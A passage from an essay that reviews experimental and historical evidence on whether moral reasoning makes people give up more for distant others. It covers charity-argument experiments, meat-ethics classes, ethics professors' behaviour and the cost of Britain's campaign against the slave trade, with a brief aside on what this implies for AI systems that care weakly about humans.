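Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, used the Moral Expansiveness Scale to compare 65 people who had donated an organ or tissue to a stranger, 119 effective altruists, and 176 ordinary adults of similar age, sex and nationality. Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, wherever the people it helps live.

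Both groups of altruists scored higher overall than the ordinary adults. Law and colleagues also looked at each category of entity separately, which is more informative than the total.

| Concern compared with ordinary adults | Organ donors | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | About the same | Lower |
| Every other category of people, including villains | Higher | Higher |
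| Animals such as dolphins and cows | Higher | Higher |
| Animals such as fish and bees | About the same | Higher |
| Plants and natural places | About the same | About the same |

The donors' pattern resembles a lower k, with more concern for distant people and no less for close ones. Effective altruists have a higher total, but they seem to have shifted some concern from the people nearest to them to people further away. This shift can't be detected from the total alone.

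Effective altruists with higher scores did not report giving away a larger share of their money or time, but they did differ in how they thought help should be directed. In one task, they chose 16 times between a charity that did more good, for instance by saving lives, and one that did less. The researchers then donated a real dollar based on one of the choices. People with higher scores picked the more effective charity more often, at no cost to themselves. Law and colleagues suggest that expansive values may predict how effective altruists set priorities better than how much they do overall. In terms of scope and weight, a wider circle seems to affect where help goes without making people give up more to provide it.

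The study was too small to settle this. With 119 people, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 and would often have missed a weaker one. Effective altruists may also be too alike, in both their scores and their giving, to reveal a relation between the two. Among the ordinary adults, people with wider circles tended slightly to report giving more money (standardised coefficient 0.14), but this could have arisen by chance (p = 0.07). Even if the relation is real, it would explain only about 2 per cent of the variation in reported giving.

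### Whether reflection made them care

People who want to seem kind, or to think of themselves as kind, can do so at very little cost on all of these measures. A respondent can move all 30 entities into the inner circle without giving up any money. People who split $1,000 between two others can't keep any of it, so they have no reason to be stingy. Social discounting comes closest to measuring how much money people would give up for someone else, but they usually don't have to give it up.

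Even honest answers would not show how people came to care as they do. Reflection may explain the effective altruists' high scores, since arguments like Singer's are central to their movement, but people who already cared about strangers may be the ones who find such arguments attractive and join. Law and colleagues cite earlier research in which organ donors stood out for their empathy and effective altruists for deliberate reasoning. Both groups have unusually wide circles, so a wide circle doesn't show that a person reasoned their way to it.

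Education doesn't have a consistent effect either. Cappelen and colleagues expected people with degrees, and people in cities, to be more universalist everywhere. Educated city dwellers were more universalist than their compatriots in Western Europe, the United States and Australia, but less universalist in the rest of the world. A degree is a poor measure of how much someone has reflected on her values, but this reversal would be surprising if learning to reason generally made people more impartial.

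The donors took the discounting task after giving a kidney, so the experience may have made them value strangers more. It also does not seem easy to lower k on purpose. Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues found in *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others* (2023) that meditation training meant to encourage kindness did not make people more generous on the task.

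Researchers comparing people who had thought hard about an argument with people who had not would learn more by estimating V and k for both groups before and after. If V went up, everyone a person cared about would benefit. If only k went down, those closest to that person would gain very little, and most of the benefit would go to people further away.

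## Experiments on whether reasoning changes what people give up

Experimenters can test what an argument does by giving it to some people at random and giving the rest something duller for comparison. Several teams have run such experiments with real money, and one with students' lunches. Other experiments have changed how widely people say they care without asking them to give up anything.

### Wider circles that cost nothing

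How many beings people include in their moral circle depends partly on how the question is worded. In *Expanding the moral circle*, Laham (2009) had some participants decide which entities to include and others decide which to exclude. Those who were excluding ended up with larger circles, perhaps because they left in anything they felt unsure about. They also later rated various outgroups as more worthy of moral treatment. But neither wording gave participants a reason to care about more beings, and no one had to give anything up for the beings they included.

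Song, Klebl and Bastian (2023), in *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self*, tested whether awe widens moral concern. Awe is the emotion people feel when they meet something so vast that it unsettles their usual view of the world. In two experiments, some participants watched videos of tornadoes, colliding water droplets or grand mountains, while others watched a man build a countertop or explain trail markers. Everyone then rated their concern, from 1 to 7, for the 30 entities on the Moral Expansiveness Scale. The awe videos produced awe, but average concern did not differ significantly between the groups.

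A stronger experience had more effect. Song and colleagues showed 62 students the Earth from space in a virtual-reality headset, while 63 others looked at a model globe and counted its lines of latitude and longitude. Average concern for 16 entities was 4.94 in the headset group and 4.34 in the globe group. As with other scores on this scale, we can't tell from the average whether scope or weight grew, and some of the rise may come from the novelty of the headset. The students answered immediately afterwards and didn't have to give anything up.

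If a few minutes in a headset can raise people's ratings, higher ratings after a philosophy class may not come from the arguments, so what people give up is a safer measure.

### One girl or millions of people

If people give more to a single child they can picture than to millions they can't, pointing this out might make them more consistent. They could either give more to the millions or give less to the child. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) tested which they would do.

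Researchers paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave figures for hunger across several African countries. Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics.

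| | Average gift after the letter about Rokia | Average gift after the letter with statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson first | $1.36 | $1.26 |

People who had read the lesson gave almost the same amount to Rokia as to the millions, because they gave Rokia half as much as people who hadn't read it. They gave the millions nine cents more, which could easily be chance. It is as if the woman who would pay £50 to protect dogs and £1 to protect pigs had noticed the inconsistency and reduced what she would pay for dogs.

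Small and colleagues got similar results without a lesson. When they added the statistics to Rokia's letter, the average gift fell from $2.38 to $1.43. In another experiment, people who had just solved arithmetic problems gave less to Rokia than people who had just written down how words such as "baby" made them feel. The tasks made no difference to gifts for the statistical victims. Small and colleagues concluded that deliberation can weaken a feeling but can't easily supply one that is missing. If that were true in general, thinking would bring strong sentiments closer to the level of weak ones without strengthening the weak ones.

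They didn't think it was true in general, but they suggested that thinking might make people more generous to those who arouse little sympathy at first, such as foreigners. They cited a study in which people judged whether AIDS patients deserved subsidised drugs. When another task distracted them, both liberals and conservatives were less willing to help patients they blamed for their infection than other patients. When they could give the question their full attention, liberals helped both groups equally, while conservatives still helped the patients they blamed less.

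The larger problem is that people may not favour Rokia in the first place. Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison and found no sign that people give more to an identified victim. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Sympathy and callousness*, lists this as a failed replication and records no other attempt. Gilad Feldman, who worked on the replication, also points to a meta-analysis of 41 effects, which found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and the amount of help given. When Maier, Feldman and their colleagues reanalysed the same studies, they found signs of publication bias and an average correlation of 0.002.

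If people give as much to the millions as to Rokia, there is no gap for a lesson to close. The original result also rests on about 30 people in each cell of the table. It shows how consistency could make people less generous, but it is poor evidence that consistency usually does.

### Ten seconds to think

*Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012), another well-known paper, seemed to show that thinking makes people selfish. People played a game in groups of four. Each player received some money and decided how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubled the pot and divided it equally, so for each dollar a player put in, all four players got 50 cents. Players who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than players who had to wait at least ten seconds.

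In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated the experiment and published the results in a *Registered Replication Report*. When they compared everyone in the two groups, the hurried players contributed 0.37 percentage points less than the others, which is practically no difference. But about two thirds of the hurried players had missed the deadline. When the laboratories left out everyone who broke the time limits, as the original analysis had done, the hurried players contributed about 10 percentage points more than the others.

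That second comparison is misleading. People who can read the instructions and decide within ten seconds may differ from those who can't, for instance because they always cooperate and have nothing to work out. Once the slow players are excluded, the two groups differ in more than the time limit. The fairer comparison gives no reason to think that the extra seconds made anyone meaner or kinder. Spending a few seconds on an unfamiliar game is also very different from reflecting on one's values, since nobody gave these players any reason to care about the others.

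### Written arguments for giving

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel tried several times to write an argument that would make people more generous, and failed. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) compared arguments with stories. One story was the true account of how a charity helped the family of Mamtha, a ten-year-old girl in India, escape forced labour in a sand mine. The argument, a version of Singer's, concluded that it is wrong not to give. A control group read part of a school physics textbook.

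Each participant then had a 10 per cent chance of winning $10 and decided in advance how much of it to donate. According to *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants* (2022), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog The Splintered Mind, people gave about $4 on average after reading the physics passage or the argument. They gave about $1 more after reading the story, and adding the argument to the story made no detectable difference. In later experiments, some arguments did increase giving, but less reliably and by less on average than stories did.

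Singer's argument did better in another experiment. In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (2020), Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues gave 975 Americans a chance to win $100 and asked how much of it they would donate to an organisation fighting global poverty. People who read nothing beforehand pledged $35.66 on average. Those who read an argument based on the drowning child pledged $41.83, and those who saw an emotional appeal with a photograph of a child pledged $45.51. The difference between the two appeals could have been due to chance.

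The evidence that the argument worked is not strong. Lindauer and colleagues had predicted the direction of the effect and used a one-tailed test, which gave p = 0.036, but their 95 per cent interval just includes no effect. The control group also read nothing, so reading almost anything related to poverty might have raised its pledges.

Participants who had read the argument reported no more sympathy for poor children than the control group did, and no significantly greater sense of responsibility. If the argument did increase their pledges, it led them to give poor children more weight without feeling more for them, much as Smith thought conscience could.

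### The contest

Schwitzgebel suspected he might be bad at writing arguments. So he and the psychologist Fiery Cushman offered $1,000, half of it for charity, for an argument that made people give more than a control group did. The rules excluded vivid emotional content and stories about individuals. The two researchers tested 20 of roughly 100 entries on about 2,500 people, then the best five on about 335 people each. A control group of 471 people read a science textbook.

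All five arguments increased donations. Schwitzgebel reports in *Contest Winner! A Philosophical Argument That Effectively Convinces Research Participants to Donate* (The Splintered Mind, 2020) that, of a possible $10, people gave on average between $3.32 and $3.98 after reading one of the arguments and $2.58 after reading the textbook. Schwitzgebel and Cushman chose the five in one round and tested them on new people in the next, so luck in the first round can't explain the difference.

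Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer wrote the winning argument. They explain that $25 can prevent a child in a poor country from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection. They suggest that most readers would pay $25,000 or more, if they could, to save their own child's sight. Surely, they argue, the suffering of children in poor countries matters more than a thousandth as much as the suffering of one's own child.

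This argument is about weight, because readers already care about poor children to some extent. It requires them to give those children only a thousandth of an enormous concern they already have. Consistency reasoning needs a strong attachment, and this argument relies on one.

Schwitzgebel, Cushman and two colleagues later tested all 90 usable arguments on 8,982 people. Their preprint, *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, reports that arguments worked better if they mentioned children, described what a donation would do, or stressed that a little money can do a lot of good. Arguments worked less well if they appealed to religion, experts or the reader's own interest, or if they claimed that all persons are equivalent, which is roughly what Sidgwick thought was self-evident.

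These features make it hard to tell whether people who gave more also cared more. A woman who learns that a $5 net can protect a child from malaria may give more because her money does more than she thought, even if she cares no more about the child than before. The trachoma argument combines a surprising price with a comparison to one's own child, and we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

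*Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) distinguishes the Golden Rule from an approach that Schwitzgebel traces to the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, which starts from how we react to someone near us and extends that concern to people further away who are similar in the ways that matter. A graduate student read all 90 arguments and found six that extended concern this way. According to The Splintered Mind (2024), people gave $3.85 after reading one of those six and $3.38 after reading one of the others. Eight arguments that asked readers to take another perspective, for instance by imagining that they didn't know who they would be, did no better than the rest.

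That fits the idea that reasoning works by extending a strong concern. But six arguments is a small sample, and they differ from the others in many ways. The most effective of all 90 arguments, which raised $4.88 on average, was one of the six, but it also had eight of the ten other features that seemed to help most.

### What a dollar from a prize is worth

Scope barely changed in the donation experiments. In Lindauer and colleagues' control group, which was given no argument, 80.6 per cent of people pledged something to the poor abroad, compared with 83.8 per cent of those given the argument. Most of the increase in the amount pledged came from larger pledges, which is closer to a change in weight.

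We can roughly estimate its size with the budget model by treating each group as a single person dividing the prize. That person's total weight on others is the share given away divided by the share kept.

| What people read | Share of the prize given | Implied total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Lindauer and colleagues) | 35.7% | 0.55 |
| Drowning-child argument (Lindauer and colleagues) | 41.8% | 0.72 |
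| Science textbook (contest) | 25.8% | 0.35 |
| Trachoma argument (contest) | 39.8% | 0.66 |

On these figures, the drowning-child argument raised total weight by about 30 per cent and the trachoma argument nearly doubled it. Many people gave nothing, half or everything, so the averages don't show how many people changed what they gave, or by how much. The average would have risen by the same $1.40 if 14 people in every hundred had switched from keeping all $10 to giving it all.

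The sacrifice was also very small. People had a one-in-ten chance of winning, so giving an extra $1.40 cost them 14 cents on average, out of money they didn't have before the experiment. They also made the decision moments after reading the argument. A commenter on The Splintered Mind who teaches Singer's essay wrote that several of his students started giving after reading it, but that those he followed up with had stopped once the semester was over. That is only an anecdote, but the experiments provide no better evidence about how long the effect lasts.

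### A class on eating meat

Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer followed people for longer and outside the laboratory. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020) describes their experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. They assigned some students to a session on the ethics of eating meat and the rest to one on charitable giving. Each student read a philosophy article on the topic, could watch a related video, and spent 50 minutes discussing it in a small group.

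The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among students who attended the session on meat, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52 per cent before the session to 45 per cent afterwards. Among students who had discussed charity, it stayed at 52 per cent. In a questionnaire, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

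So meat purchases fell by about one-seventh. Presumably few students were indifferent to animal suffering before the class, which was about whether they should give up something they enjoyed because of it. This is therefore the clearest case here of a weak concern gaining weight, and students had to give something up again at each lunch. The sacrifice was small, since a student who skips the burger still gets lunch. The receipts also don't show what students ate at home.

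It's less clear that the argument caused the fall in meat purchases. The students talked about meat with their classmates and a teaching assistant, and some of them watched a video, so they may have been responding to pictures or to what their classmates thought. In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer had 730 students read and discuss an argument for vegetarianism and showed half of them footage from factory farms. Meat purchases fell again, but all of these students studied the argument, so there was no untreated group to compare them with, and the fall may have had other causes.

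A small change of this kind can last. Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante (2023), in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years*, found that a 50-minute talk cut students' choices of meat by 5.6 percentage points, and the effect showed no sign of fading over the three years. But the talk was about the climate and the students' own health, so they could have eaten less meat without giving animals any more weight.

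### What ethics professors believe and do

Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethics professors are no more ethical than other professors, according to Marginal Revolution's summary of their research in *Can Philosophy Make People Generous?* (2020). If an hour of moral argument changes what students eat, one might have expected a career of it to change people a great deal.

*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reports that 60 per cent of ethicists thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, and the differences in meat eating between the groups were small enough to be chance.

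The same survey asked about donations to charity in 2008. Schwitzgebel gives the figures in the comments on The Splintered Mind.

| | Gave nothing | Typical share of income among those who gave |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 4% | 3.7% |
| Other philosophers | 10% | 2.6% |
| Professors outside philosophy | 6% | 3.6% |

Ethicists gave more than other philosophers but about the same as everyone else, and Schwitzgebel finds this hard to interpret. People weren't assigned to these careers at random, so those who became ethicists might have given less than average if they had become chemists, in which case ethics did lead them to give more. But the figures are not evidence of this, and since they are self-reported, the ethicists could have overstated their giving.

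The findings on students and ethics professors may not conflict as much as they seem to. The argument was new to most of the students, and the researchers measured what they bought soon afterwards. Ethics professors have known the arguments for years, so any effect on their diet probably happened long ago. Those who still eat meat have had plenty of time to find a reason to treat pigs differently from dogs, or to get used to eating meat without one.

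People in the prize experiments gave away a much larger share of the prize than the professors gave of their income. In the budget model, someone who gives away 3.6 per cent of her income has a total weight on others of about 0.037. The people who read a science textbook before dividing a possible $10 seemed to have a weight of 0.35, more than nine times as much. They were American online workers rather than professors, but they are unlikely to have been nine times as generous. People are much freer with a prize they may never receive than with their salaries, and nobody has yet shown that an argument that persuades them to give away another dollar of the prize would persuade them to give away the same share of a salary.

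## Historical records of what Britain paid to end the slave trade

Experiments on moral argument have involved only small prizes and students' lunches, but Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade lasted sixty years, and about 5,000 Britons died in it, most of them from disease. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. If reflection has ever led a whole country to give more weight to a concern that used to be weak, this is the most likely case.

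### From petitions to patrols

Opponents of the slave trade founded a national committee in London in 1787. The next year, campaigners sent Parliament 102 petitions with probably more than 60,000 signatures. In 1791–92 they sent 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the country's adult men. After the House of Commons rejected an abolition bill in 1791, many people stopped buying sugar from the West Indies, where enslaved Africans grew it. Thomas Clarkson, who toured the country for the campaign, estimated that 300,000 people had given it up.

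The Commons voted for abolition in 1792, but the House of Lords delayed it, and the French Revolution then made conservatives afraid of any reform. Parliament banned the trade to recently captured colonies in 1806 and the whole British trade in 1807.

Other countries went on trading slaves. The Royal Navy kept a squadron off West Africa from 1819 to 1869, with fewer than ten ships at first and about thirty by the late 1840s. Slavers could often escape it by changing flags, and they still shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850. Britain bribed and threatened other governments and fought a short undeclared war with Brazil in 1850. The trade ended after Cuba banned slave imports in 1867.

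Campaigners had expected planters to treat enslaved people better once they could no longer import replacements. That didn't happen, so in 1823 the campaigners began to demand emancipation. Ten years later they sent Parliament 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters. The act of 1833 promised to free the slaves in the West Indian colonies by 1840, after a period of forced "apprenticeship", and gave their owners £20 million. Apprenticeship was so much like slavery that another campaign forced the government to end it in 1838.

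Sugar grown by free workers cost more to produce, and high import duties kept cheaper foreign sugar out of British shops. In 1846 Parliament cut those duties and let in sugar from Cuba and Brazil, where slaves still grew it.

### What Kaufmann and Pape counted

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, nearly eight times the share that rich countries gave in untied aid between 1975 and 1996.

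| Cost | Share of national income per year | Who lost most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% | Taxpayers |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% | Taxpayers |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% | Taxpayers |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% | Consumers |
| The slave trade and supplies for it | 0.55% | Slave traders and their suppliers |
| Fewer exports to West Africa | 0.17% | Manufacturers and merchants |
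| Fewer exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% | Manufacturers and merchants |
| Carrying sugar | 0.23% | Shippers |

These items add up to 1.95 per cent, but Kaufmann and Pape print a total of 1.78 per cent and don't explain the difference.

Taxpayers and consumers bore less than a quarter of the cost. The rest was business that British firms lost, which is harder to measure than money spent because a merchant who leaves one trade can move his ships and capital into another. *Britain Slavery and anti slavery* (2021), a briefing by the campaigning group History Reclaimed, cites the historian David Eltis as saying that Britain spent almost as much on suppressing the trade in the 47 years from 1816 as it had earned in slave-trading profits over the same length of time before 1807. But Kaufmann and Pape put the yearly loss from the slave trade at eleven times the cost of suppression, so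 they must have counted much more than profit. Their 1.8 per cent may be closer to the business Britain gave up than to how much poorer it became.

Some of these losses also aren't evidence of weight. A slave trader who went out of business in 1807 made no sacrifice for Africans, since he would have carried on if Parliament had let him. The evidence has to come from people who supported abolition and paid for it.

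### What taxpayers and consumers knew

Some supporters knew what they stood to lose. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned for abolition because the trade was inhumane, while acknowledging that abolition would probably reduce their exports to Africa. Families who gave up sugar also made a small, voluntary sacrifice. Most people who signed petitions gave up nothing by signing, so the growing number of signatures is better evidence of how far the dislike of slavery had spread than of how much weight people gave it.

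Kaufmann and Pape put the national debt at £800 million, or about 225 per cent of a year's output, so the £20 million in compensation was more than 5 per cent of a year's output. People expected it to require a 4 per cent increase in taxes for ten years. Taxes were already high, and voters and politicians were calling for cuts, so Britain was not just spending money it had to spare. In that respect, the case passes the check on whether people have made a greater sacrifice or only become richer.

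But the £20 million is an odd measure of concern for enslaved people, because it all went to their owners. Most abolitionists opposed the payment, since they denied that anyone could own a person. Parliament approved it largely because its upper-class members didn't want to set a precedent for taking property without paying, so the sum partly reflects the weight they gave to property.

Protecting British colonial sugar from foreign competition cost consumers between £5 million and £5.5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. The United Kingdom had about 27 million people, so this was about four shillings each, or £1 a year for a family of five. That was two weeks' wages for a labourer earning ten shillings a week, although poor families bought less sugar than average and so paid less.

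Abolitionist leaders usually played down the cost of each new step, while their opponents publicised it energetically. By the early 1840s, long debates over the sugar duties had clearly shown that free labour was more expensive. The lost exports were probably much less noticeable, except to the firms concerned, because no one received a bill for them.

### Whether abolition served British interests

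Historians have disagreed about whether ending the slave trade was an economic sacrifice for Britain. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that slavery in the sugar islands was already declining, and that abolition and emancipation suited British capitalism. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that British slavery was at the height of its potential in 1807, and that a public campaign had forced the government to act against the country's economic interests.

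The trade figures support Drescher. British ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

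After a decade of debate, a writer in the New York Review of Books judged that Drescher had undercut a vital part of Williams's thesis, but thought he should have distinguished more clearly between the colonies' profits and their structural weaknesses. Williams also made claims that could be true even if slavery was still profitable when Parliament turned against it. For example, *Slavery and British Industrialisation* explains that he thought slavery had influenced the pattern and timing of the Industrial Revolution.

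The votes in Parliament are also hard to explain by economic interest. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan examined votes on whether to end the naval patrols, which were expensive and brought Britain no direct economic benefit. They found that ideology, meaning principled opposition to the slave trade, was the main factor behind support for the patrols. This shows that many politicians acted on a principle, but it doesn't explain how they came to hold it.

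### A dislike that lay idle

By the mid-eighteenth century, most Britons had long thought slavery immoral because it violated a basic right to liberty. A 1772 court case established that any slave who reached British soil became free, and people largely stopped defending slavery on principle. Yet almost nobody campaigned against the slave trade or slavery overseas before the early 1780s. The public's dislike of slavery was therefore both real and weak, so this case meets the check on the starting point.

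Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) connects the move from antislavery sentiment to action with the American Revolution. The quarrel over the colonists' political rights drew attention to slavery and gave its opponents a moral legitimacy they had never had in Britain. A Revolution 250 Podcast episode with Brown, also titled *Moral Capital*, describes abolition as one way for Britons to restore their moral capital, or their standing as a people who did right.

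In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, Brown said that ideals "were not enough" and that change also had to seem useful to very important people. He thinks it takes no great moral insight to see that slavery raises ethical problems. Greek and Roman writers defended slavery at length, which suggests that other people had questioned it. If people could see the objection for two thousand years without starting a movement, the objection alone can't explain why one started in the 1780s.

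Even being enslaved did not always turn people against slavery. Brown describes West African princes who had traded slaves before slavers captured them and shipped them to the Americas. After they got home, they went back to trading slaves. They seem to have believed that slavery was wrong only for people of their rank.

The campaigners also taught the public a great deal, with pamphlets that described the horrors of the slave ships. Like the woman who learns how much pigs suffer, a reader might give up more for enslaved people without giving more weight to each unit of suffering. We can't tell from the record how much people were moved by what they learned and how much by thinking about their values.

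### A minority both parties needed

Kaufmann and Pape attribute much of Britain's persistence to Dissenters, Protestants such as Baptists, Quakers and Methodists who worshipped outside the Church of England. The three largest groups made up only about 3.5 per cent of adults in 1807 and 6 per cent by the mid-1830s. But many Dissenters belonged to the urban middle class, which gained most from the Reform Act of 1832, and after the act Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters. In elections from 1835 to 1857, the gap between the two main parties was 4 to 16 per cent of the vote, so either party could lose power if enough Dissenters turned against it.

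Politicians normally trade votes, each supporting something the other wants. The committed abolitionists in Parliament, mockingly called the Saints, would not compromise on slavery and disagreed about almost everything else, so they had nothing to trade. Party leaders gave them what they wanted anyway, in order to look more legitimate or avoid losing votes, a bargain Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll". Once the Dissenters had this power, governments found it safer to keep paying for suppression than to stop, especially as hardly anyone organised against it.

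The Dissenters' motives were mixed. Many saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as one corrupt system that also oppressed them at home, by taxing them for a church they didn't attend and keeping them out of universities and public offices. They also feared that God would punish Britain. James Stephen, an Anglican abolitionist, told readers in 1807 to "look to Africa and to the West Indies for the sources of his wrath". Kaufmann and Pape conclude that these religious and national concerns did more to make abolitionists accept high costs than any belief in a universal moral community did.

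If so, some abolitionists resembled John, who gives up meat to prevent cruelty to people. Yet fear of punishment can't be the whole explanation. Someone who expects God to punish his country for slavery must already think slavery is a terrible wrong, and Dissenters thought so partly because they believed Africans were God's children and could reason like them. Their fear made them act on that judgment more, without necessarily making them fonder of Africans.

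So Britain's efforts after 1832 mostly fail the check on power and organisation. A minority with strong convictions gained votes, and government policy changed even if the average person's concern did not. An AI with weak care for humans would be like the wider public without the Dissenters, because nothing in it would push it to act on that care. If many AIs shared power and a few cared strongly about humans, those few might win concessions, but only if the others needed their support.

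### Cheap sugar in 1846

In 1841 the Whig government proposed to end the extra duties on foreign sugar. Most abolitionists opposed the proposal because British shoppers would then be paying slave plantations in Cuba and Brazil. The government fell after thirty-three Whig members of Parliament deserted it over the issue. In 1846 the Dissenters made the same argument against ending the duties and lost.

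After apprenticeship ended, far fewer people were willing to work on the West Indian plantations, and production collapsed. The average price of sugar in Britain rose to its highest in twenty years, according to Absell (2025), in *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846*. Britain charged a duty of 63 shillings per hundredweight on foreign raw sugar, against 14 on sugar from the colonies. The Sugar Act cut the foreign duty to 21 shillings, and Parliament removed the remaining difference by 1854.

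Lord George Bentinck, who wanted to protect the colonial planters, claimed that every man in England outside the circle of free traders would "cheerfully consent to pay the additional penny per pound". That would have cost about 20 pence per person a year, based on his estimate of how much sugar the country would consume. The Commons passed the act by 265 votes to 135.

Absell estimates that the cut increased sugar consumption by 31 to 43 per cent, and that trade with Cuba and Brazil accounted for 57 per cent of the gain to consumers. Kaufmann and Pape report that slave exports from West Africa then rose to more than 78,000 people a year, largely because of the cut. The navy was trying to stop ships from carrying enslaved people to the plantations whose sugar Britain was now buying.

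People had not simply stopped caring about slavery. Huzzey (2010), in *Free Trade, Free Labour, and Slave Sugar in Victorian Britain*, describes the dispute over sugar duties as a contest between two kinds of anti-slavery thought. One held that free labour was more productive as well as morally better, so slave plantations would lose in open competition. Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, the official record of the debate, lists a petition for equal duties from committee members of an anti-slavery society in Southampton. Other supporters of the act argued that people on the Continent would eat slave-grown sugar whatever Britain did. Many anti-slavery societies had declined since emancipation, but the Voluntary Action History Society's *Anti-Slavery after Emancipation* (2013) warns against taking this as a sign that public feeling had declined too.

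Still, the argument that buying the cheaper sugar would also defeat slavery was convenient. People who want to stop paying for a principle have a motive to look for reasons why they needn't, and clever people are good at finding them. By 1846, experience in the West Indies had already given Parliament strong evidence that free labour was not cheaper.

Britain had never applied the principle to everything it bought. According to Hansard, one speaker pointed out in February 1845 that the country took slave-grown coffee, tobacco and cotton as readily as the same goods from free workers. Cotton was essential to British industry, and refusing the slave-grown crop would have hurt far more than paying extra for sugar. In 1850 Parliament defeated a proposal to withdraw the African squadron, partly because some members thought that giving up would damage national prestige. But on Kaufmann and Pape's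 sixty-year averages, the patrols, diplomacy and courts that Britain kept cost about a fifth as much as the policy it gave up, which had made sugar noticeably more expensive for shoppers.

### How much the public had to care

The sugar duties could have won support from people who cared very little about any one victim. Suppose that the duties had held the slave trade to its average of 52,500 people a year, and that cutting them caused the whole increase to 78,000. The duties would then have kept 25,500 people a year off the slave ships, at a cost to consumers of about £200 for each. But a voter who supported the duties paid only his own four shillings, or £0.20, while everyone else paid too. If he thought that being enslaved was as bad for the victim as losing £1,000 would be for him, the duties were worth the money to him as long as he gave each victim a weight above

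0.20 / (25,500 × 1,000) ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁹

or about one part in 130 million. This is only a rough calculation, and the duties also protected British planters, but a much larger or smaller figure for the harm wouldn't change the lesson. When a law makes millions of people share the cost of helping thousands, each of them needs very little concern to favour it.

The same calculation makes it harder to treat the 1846 act as a direct measure of the public's concern. Even someone who cared very slightly should have wanted to keep the duties if he believed they prevented that much slavery, but many supporters of the act said they didn't believe this. Most working people couldn't vote, and those who could had to weigh a certain saving against a distant effect that politicians disputed.

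Thinly spread costs probably explain more about 1807 than the Dissenters' votes, since few Dissenters had political power before 1832. Only about thirty members of the Commons were firmly committed to abolition at the time, and the West Indian interest had roughly as many reliable supporters. The petitions had shown that abolition was popular, so conservative leaders could look responsive by granting it. Most of the immediate losses fell on a small group of traders and planters, and the other proposed reforms threatened the leaders' own power much more. Weak public sentiment could be enough in those conditions, provided somebody organised it.

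By 1833 the minority's leverage mattered more. Emancipation came within about a year of the Reform Act, after campaigners had made candidates promise to vote for it. If slowly growing public concern had been the main cause, we would have less reason to expect emancipation to pass just when Dissenters gained votes. Public concern may well have grown too, but we can explain the timing and the size of the sacrifice without assuming it grew much.

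### The Quakers who gave up their slaves

Reflection more plausibly changed the Quakers, who began as slave owners and slave traders. From the 1680s, some of them argued that slavery contradicted the pacifism, simplicity and humility that all Quakers professed, because it required violence, brought wealth and encouraged pride in controlling others. Quakers had no priests who could declare these critics unorthodox, so the argument went on for decades. In the 1760s and 1770s, they decided that anyone who kept slaves could no longer be a member.

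Owners who complied gave up valuable property because of an argument about consistency, well before any national campaign. But the argument relied on pacifism, simplicity and humility, which many Quakers already held strongly, and not just on a slight concern for Africans. Brown adds that these Quakers worried they had become less devout than their grandparents, and that opposing slavery helped them decide what being a Quaker meant.

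Even those values did not always prevail. In Pennsylvania and the other northern colonies, slaves were never more than about a fifth of the population, and poor white people did the same kinds of work, so Quakers could question slavery without threatening the whole social order. Barbados also had many Quakers in the late seventeenth century, and a few objected to slavery. But the island's economy depended on slave-grown sugar. Opponents soon silenced the objectors, and the Quakers there never became significant abolitionists.

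## Spending on foreigners and consumption of farmed animals

Campaigns as costly as Britain's against the slave trade are rare, but governments spend money on foreigners every year, and most people decide several times a week whether to eat an animal. These choices have left long records of what people gave up, but we still have to work out for whose sake they gave it up.

### Aid to poor countries

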